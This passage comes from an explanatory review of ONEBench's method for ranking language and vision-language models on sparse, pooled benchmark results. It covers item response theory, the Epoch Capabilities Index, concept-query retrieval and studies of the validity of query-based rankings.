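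With some gaps of this kind, ONEBench should rank models better than an average does. Suppose model A has taken only an easy test of 100 questions, B only a hard test of 100, and C both. A and C each get 90 right on the easy test. On the hard test, B gets 60 right and C gets 40. The averages put B last, with 60% against 90% for A and 65% for C. A pairwise fit compares models only on questions they share, so it ties A with C and puts B above both. That order is sensible if the tests differ only in difficulty.

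If the easy test was mathematics and the hard one was law, the same fit is a guess, because nobody has tested A on law or B on mathematics. C's results can be used to compare A and B only if models that are good at one subject are also good at the other. More questions of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show whether that assumption is true.

The removal experiments don't address this. Each also used only one source leaderboard, so none covered the merged pool, where whole groups of models have no results on whole test sets. A better check would start from a complete table of results, delete those of particular models on particular test sets in realistic patterns, and compare the new ranking with the original.

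Himmi and colleagues did something similar with their own method, removing a system's results on entire tasks from benchmark data that included more than 131 million scores. Their method fills the gaps before ranking. If a task shows A ahead of B and has no result for C, the full order could be C-A-B, A-C-B or A-B-C. The method counts all three orders equally, so A beats B with probability 1, A beats C with probability 2/3 and B beats C with probability 1/3. It then adds up these probabilities as a Borda count.

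When 5% to 40% of task scores were missing, the resulting rankings agreed with their complete-data versions more closely than rankings by average did, typically by more than 0.1 in τ. Himmi and colleagues compared each method with its own ranking on complete data. This avoids the circularity of ONEBench's comparison but measures only stability, so even a method that always listed the models alphabetically would score perfectly.

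The filling rule places an untested system in the middle of the ranking on average, so skipping a test can help a weak system and hurt a strong one. ONEBench adds nothing for a missing result, which seems safer when strong models often lack results on old tests. The ONEBench paper lacks the confidence intervals that Himmi and colleagues give for each pair of systems, which show whether the data can distinguish the two.

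### Estimating the difficulty of questions

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, deals with incomplete results by estimating the questions as well as the test-takers. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. If a = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula for a match between the model and the question. Once earlier models have fixed a and b, a new model needs no rival on the same question. Its own answers are enough to place it on the scale.

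In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) use these estimates to pick, after each answer, the question that is most informative at the model's current estimated ability, so weak models get easier questions and strong ones harder ones. The researchers fitted the formula to 102 language models, then tested six others at many stages of training.

They judged each method by how well it predicted a model's rank on a different benchmark for the same ability. With ten questions, accuracy on random questions missed the rank by 20.0 places on average, ability estimates from random questions by 14.1, and ability estimates from chosen questions by 10.1. With 500 questions, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3. Predicting results on other data is a better test than agreement with an average on the same data, and ONEBench's developers could use it by holding back whole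 test sets.

Critics had found that item response methods make scores fluctuate more from one training stage to the next. Hofmann and colleagues confirmed this for an earlier method, which scored 30.5 on their measure of fluctuation, against 19.8 for plain accuracy on 100 random questions. But choosing the questions adaptively brought fluctuation down to 6.1. It also reduced the average number of mislabelled MMLU questions in a test of 100 from 0.75 to 0.01, since such questions tend to be poor at separating stronger models from weaker ones.

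The disadvantage is that the difficulty scale depends on older models. All the questions that none of them could answer get the same maximum difficulty, so the scale can't separate newer models that solve some of these, and someone has to refit it regularly. Bowyer and colleagues show that prediction from old results can fail badly. When they learned from the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%, the τ of their kernel method fell from 0.84 to 0.51. An item response method fell from 0.80 to 0.73, and the plain mean of random questions only from 0.77 to 0.76. ONEBench doesn't need difficulty estimates from earlier models, which is an advantage when models improve quickly.

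Researchers still disagree about whether one ability per model is enough. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they fitted a single ability across all six benchmarks than when they fitted each benchmark separately, and giving each model several abilities didn't help. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, found that using several abilities did help on a much broader collection of tasks. Their dataset, WILD, has answers from 65 models to all of its 109,564 questions, which cover 163 tasks. They gave each model one general ability and three further ones, and let the method choose the questions. After 16 questions, the method predicted a new model's accuracy on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below seven percentage points.

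Krumdick and colleagues also considered price, because some questions cost 60 times as much to run as others. By favouring cheap, informative questions, they reached that accuracy with 22,000 tokens (word fragments) instead of 141,000. Their method accepts only right-or-wrong results, so it couldn't use ONEBench's translation scores or user votes in their current form. But someone could use a complete table like WILD to test how ONEBench handles realistic gaps.

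### A merged scale in regular use

The Epoch Capabilities Index already combines results from whole benchmarks in much the way ONEBench proposes to combine single questions. Epoch AI uses scores from 41 benchmarks and estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on one scale, with a method similar to item response theory. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing.

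Unlike ONEBench's rankings, the index is up to date. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The next month, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the same newsletter.

Because the index is calculated from scores, it also keeps information that a ranking discards. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score, so a reader can estimate how well a model should do as well as see which models it beats. But the index can't use votes on which of two replies is better, and it can't rank models on a chosen set of questions.

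Epoch AI's method shares ONEBench's assumption that one number can describe a model. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It fits four abilities instead, and cites an analysis by Epoch which suggests that even AI models alone differ along more than one dimension. Epoch AI calls its method "just an early attempt" and wants better infrastructure for making benchmark scores comparable. ONEBench needs this too, because its sources ran their models separately and no method of combining results can distinguish a weaker model from a worse prompt.

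## Ranking models on a capability the user names

A user who needs a model for one purpose can send ONEBench a capability query, and ONEBench ranks models only on the samples that match it. Ghosh and colleagues use "capability" for both tasks and concepts. A task is what a sample asks a model to do, such as captioning, translation or multiple-choice question answering. A concept is what the sample is about, such as geometry, makeup or vaccines. ONEBench labels samples only with their task, because nobody could list in advance every concept that users might ask about. When a user names a concept, ONEBench searches for samples that match it.

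### From a request to a ranking

The ONEBench paper gives the example of a biochemist who wants help designing experiments with antibodies and types "antibodies". ONEBench passes the word through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text or images into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists. The embedding model is all-MiniLM-L6-v2 for the language pool and SigLIP-B16 for the vision-language pool.

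ONEBench then compares the query's list with each sample's by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It keeps the nearest samples that score above a threshold of 0.3 for language or 0.7 for vision-language. Different embedding models produce similarities on different scales, so the higher threshold doesn't mean a stricter search. Within one pool, raising the threshold excludes more off-topic samples but leaves fewer results for ranking the models.

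ONEBench then applies any metadata filters. Some test sets have more detailed metadata than others. MMMU, for example, records image type, question type and subject area. Finally, ONEBench fits the Plackett–Luce model to the stored model rankings for the remaining samples. No AI model has to answer new questions, so producing a ranking for "antibodies" takes little more work than a search.

### How well the search finds relevant samples

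Ghosh and colleagues tested the search with 40 concepts in both pools and ten visual concepts, such as "woman holding an umbrella", in the vision-language pool only. Two annotators judged whether the retrieved samples were relevant. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.79 for language and 0.91 for vision-language. Cohen's κ is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For instance, if both annotators had marked 80% of the samples relevant, they would have agreed on 68% by chance, and a κ of 0.79 would mean they agreed on 93%.

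The paper scores the search itself by average precision, which is higher when relevant samples come earlier in the list. For each relevant sample, it takes the fraction of samples up to and including that one that are relevant, then averages these fractions. If the first and third of four samples are relevant, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If the third and fourth are relevant instead, it is (1/3 + 2/4)/2 = 0.42. The mean over all concepts was 0.85 for language and 0.73 for vision-language.

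The vision-language mean averages concept scores that range from 0.20 for "apple ipad" to 1.00 for "game of football". Eleven of the 50 concepts score below 0.5, including "vaccines" at 0.34 and "law" at 0.41. No language concept scores below 0.54. Some concepts score very differently in the two pools. "Makeup" scores 1.00 in language and 0.22 in vision-language, while "food chain" scores 0.54 in language and 1.00 in vision-language.

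Average precision suits people who read search results from the top, but ONEBench's ranking doesn't give the first sample more weight than the last. If a search returns 50 relevant samples followed by 50 irrelevant ones, its average precision is a perfect 1, even though half the samples used to rank the models are irrelevant. The share of relevant samples would be a better guide to the ranking's quality, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report it.

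Precision also doesn't measure how many relevant samples a search misses. A problem about heat flow may never mention thermodynamics, and a search that overlooks such problems will favour questions that name the subject over questions that apply it. A search is also limited to what the pool contains. ONEBench-LLM includes no dedicated programming test, so a query for "python code" has to draw on scattered sources, such as computer science questions in MMLU and users' prompts in Chatbot Arena. The average precision for that query is still 0.89.

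### Whether the ranking depends on the query

Queries are useful only if they change the ranking. To test whether they do, Ghosh and colleagues retrieved the samples closest to each of the 40 language concepts, ranked the models on them, and compared the result with the ranking on the whole pool. They did the same with five random draws of each size, because a ranking based on few samples will differ somewhat from the overall one however the samples are chosen.

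| Samples | τ with overall ranking, random draw | τ with overall ranking, query | Pairs reversed, random draw | Pairs reversed, query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 11% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1% | 4.5% |

Queries change the ranking only slightly more than chance does. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), a framework for judging benchmark quality, an average τ above 0.7 counts as high consistency between benchmarks in the same field. By that rule of thumb, a ranking from 1,000 samples about a single concept is highly consistent with the ranking on the whole pool.

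Ghosh and colleagues infer from these results that "models specialize across domains", but a random draw of the same size controls only for the number of samples. A query can also change which test sets the samples come from, how the questions are asked, and which models have results. A query for "law" may draw heavily on LegalBench, which only HELM supplies. A query for "makeup" may draw on HellaSwag, which contains how-to passages and comes only from the Open LLM Leaderboard. So the two rankings could differ even if no model were relatively better at law than at makeup.

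The results for 10,000 samples suggest that something like this is happening. The language pool has fewer than 100,000 samples and can hardly contain 10,000 about perfume or sheet music. Most of the samples retrieved for such concepts must be about something else, yet the gap in τ between queries and random draws is still 0.07, compared with 0.10 for 100 samples. Part of the gap may come from the subject, since the 10,000 samples closest to "biochemistry" probably lean towards science, but the search may also favour certain test sets. The paper's further claim that more specific queries produce more distinct rankings doesn't follow either, because the experiment varied the number of samples, not the specificity of the queries.

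The format of a question can affect rankings even when its content stays the same. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models questions from multiple-choice tests without the options, and had another model check their free-form answers against the reference. The ranks of several models changed significantly. One reason is that models can often find the right answer from the options alone. When Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, it scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 87% on HellaSwag. A model's result on a HellaSwag question about makeup may therefore show little about its knowledge of makeup.

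Question format doesn't always matter so much. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six chatbots on 150 news questions, asked both with and without answer options, and found the same ranking both times. But six models leave far fewer close pairs that could swap places than the 179 entries in ONEBench's two language lists.

If models specialised in broad abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank them more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark would. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* with 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among the capability benchmarks, those testing different abilities often agreed on rankings as closely as those testing the same ability. In some cases, benchmarks with the same answer format or task structure agreed more closely than benchmarks of the same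 ability.

This weakens the case for specialisation, but "reasoning" and "knowledge" are much broader than "vaccines", and models could still differ on narrow subjects. BenchHub found that the order of models changed between subjects, which supports this possibility.

A fairer control for ONEBench would keep the mix of test sets fixed. One could match each sample a query retrieves with a random sample from the same test set that covers another subject and has results for the same models. If the ranking on the retrieved samples still differed from the overall ranking more than the ranking on the matched samples did, the subject would be a much more likely cause.

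### Changes at the top of the ranking

Ghosh and colleagues report much larger changes among the best few models, which are the ones users mostly care about. They compared the overall ranking of the top models with their ranking on each of the 50 concepts in the vision-language pool. The mean τ was 0.22 for the top five and 0.12 for the top ten, so roughly 40% of pairs of models were in reverse order. The models' ranks differed by almost eight places on average. They conclude that no single model is best for everything.

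Selecting the top models first makes changes in rank look larger, because the overall leader can only keep its place or fall. Random error alone will tend to move the top models down. The paper supports its conclusion with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction. If the test compared the ranks of models selected this way, it could find a significant difference even if no model were specialised.

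The top models are also likely to be close in strength. If five models were equally good at everything, their order on any new set of questions would be random, and the average τ would be 0. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tables of data, includes a proof that, as two benchmarks of equal size grow, the disagreement between their rankings depends only on the pair of models that is hardest to tell apart. The comparison of top models needed a random baseline like the one for the language pool, but the ONEBench paper doesn't give one.

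Missing results may account for some of the eight places. The overall leader, GPT-4o, appears only in the VHELM list. If a query returns mostly samples from test sets that only LMMs-Eval supplies, such as ScienceQA and DocVQA, GPT-4o has few or no results on them. The paper doesn't explain where it ranks such a model.

### When relevant questions give the wrong ranking

Even a perfect search would not guarantee a useful ranking. The samples it finds might cover only part of the capability the user cares about (poor content validity), or they might rank models differently from another test of the same capability (poor convergent validity). *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for finding both problems. The tool covers about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark suites, including several that are also in ONEBench.

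BenchBrowser has a language model write three example test questions for the user's request, then searches for items similar to those rather than searching with the user's own words. The language model then removes results that are obviously off-topic. Searching with example questions helps because test items seldom name the skill they test. WinoGrande, for example, tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, but its items never mention pronoun resolution. WinoGrande is also in ONEBench's pool, where a search for "pronoun resolution" could easily miss it.

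For requests about subjects, writing example questions raised the share of the first 20 items that a language model judged relevant or partly relevant from 76% to 89%. For practical requests, such as tips for winter gardening, the share barely changed, at 57% with the original words and 56% with the examples. ONEBench could adopt this step without changing how it ranks models.

Diddee and colleagues studied content validity by varying one detail of a request at a time. When they asked for items about writing a function in Python, the judge model rated 87% of the results as relevant. The figure was 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A model's "programming" score in these benchmarks may therefore be a poor measure of how well it writes Go. The results of a broad ONEBench query would reflect any such imbalance in the pool, and the user would see it only by inspecting the retrieved samples.

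Ten practitioners in natural language processing also made 2,460 judgments of BenchBrowser's results for two sets of requests, one collected from practitioners and one for which a dedicated benchmark already existed. Three people rated each item as relevant, partly relevant or irrelevant. With half a point for partly relevant items, the average score was 0.70 for the practitioners' requests and 0.58 for those with a dedicated benchmark.

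The raters agreed much less than those in the ONEBench study. Fleiss's κ, a similar measure for more than two raters, was 0.13 for the first set and 0.29 for the second. The requests may partly explain the difference, because it is easier to decide whether a sample is about a boat than whether a right answer shows that a model can detect emotional support in a conversation. ONEBench's high agreement may not hold for requests about abilities like that one.

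Diddee and colleagues then tested convergent validity for the requests that had a dedicated benchmark. They ranked eight open models on that benchmark and on the retrieved items, and reported results only for requests whose items the human raters had found at least partly relevant on average. Because a small sample can change a ranking by itself, they also checked how well equally small samples of the dedicated benchmark reproduced its full ranking. The retrieved items preserved the benchmark's order of models for some requests and partly reversed it for others.

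One such request was for help in learning about the Hindu religion. The dedicated benchmark, from a collection called BIG-bench, consists of multiple-choice questions, such as which gods are associated with a flying elephant. The retrieved items included HellaSwag passages to complete, such as one on how to learn about ancient Hinduism. Models at the top of the BIG-bench test could rank almost last on the HellaSwag items, which test whether a model can pick a sensible continuation rather than whether it knows facts about Hinduism.

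ONEBench's retrieval study measured only whether samples were relevant, and relevant samples can still produce a ranking that misleads the user. Converting scores to rankings would not have helped with the Hindu example, because both tests mark answers as right or wrong and different models score higher on each.

ONEBench may work better for plain subjects than for practical requests. Diddee and colleagues searched a smaller collection, made up of MMLU and a set of hard BIG-bench tasks, for items on 58 of that collection's own subjects and tasks. Models' scores on the retrieved items correlated fairly well with their scores on the matching tests. This was easier than searching ONEBench's more varied pool, because the formats were more alike and the search could return items from the matching test itself.

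The BenchBrowser results are also limited, because they come from eight fairly small models and a few requests, and they don't show which of two conflicting rankings would serve the user better. They don't bear on ONEBench's overall ranking or its fitting method. Someone could run a similar test on ONEBench with its existing data by removing MedQA from the pool, querying for medicine, and comparing the resulting ranking with the one on MedQA. HELM supplies results for both MedQA and MMLU, so many of the same models could appear in both rankings.

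Another way to handle a request written in ordinary language is to select whole benchmarks. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses from a collection of 77 benchmarks and, when too few match, searches Hugging Face, a public repository of models and datasets. For a request to test broad general knowledge with light reasoning, it proposed MMLU, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, among others. The user can edit the list before the system runs the tests.

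In a trial of 100 requests, One-Eval produced a complete, runnable plan with datasets and metrics for 84 without human help. The trial measured whether the plans could run, but not whether the benchmarks suited the requests. Running every model on the same complete benchmarks avoids the gaps in ONEBench's stored results, but it takes far more computation than a search and can't pick out the few questions about antibodies in a general biology test.
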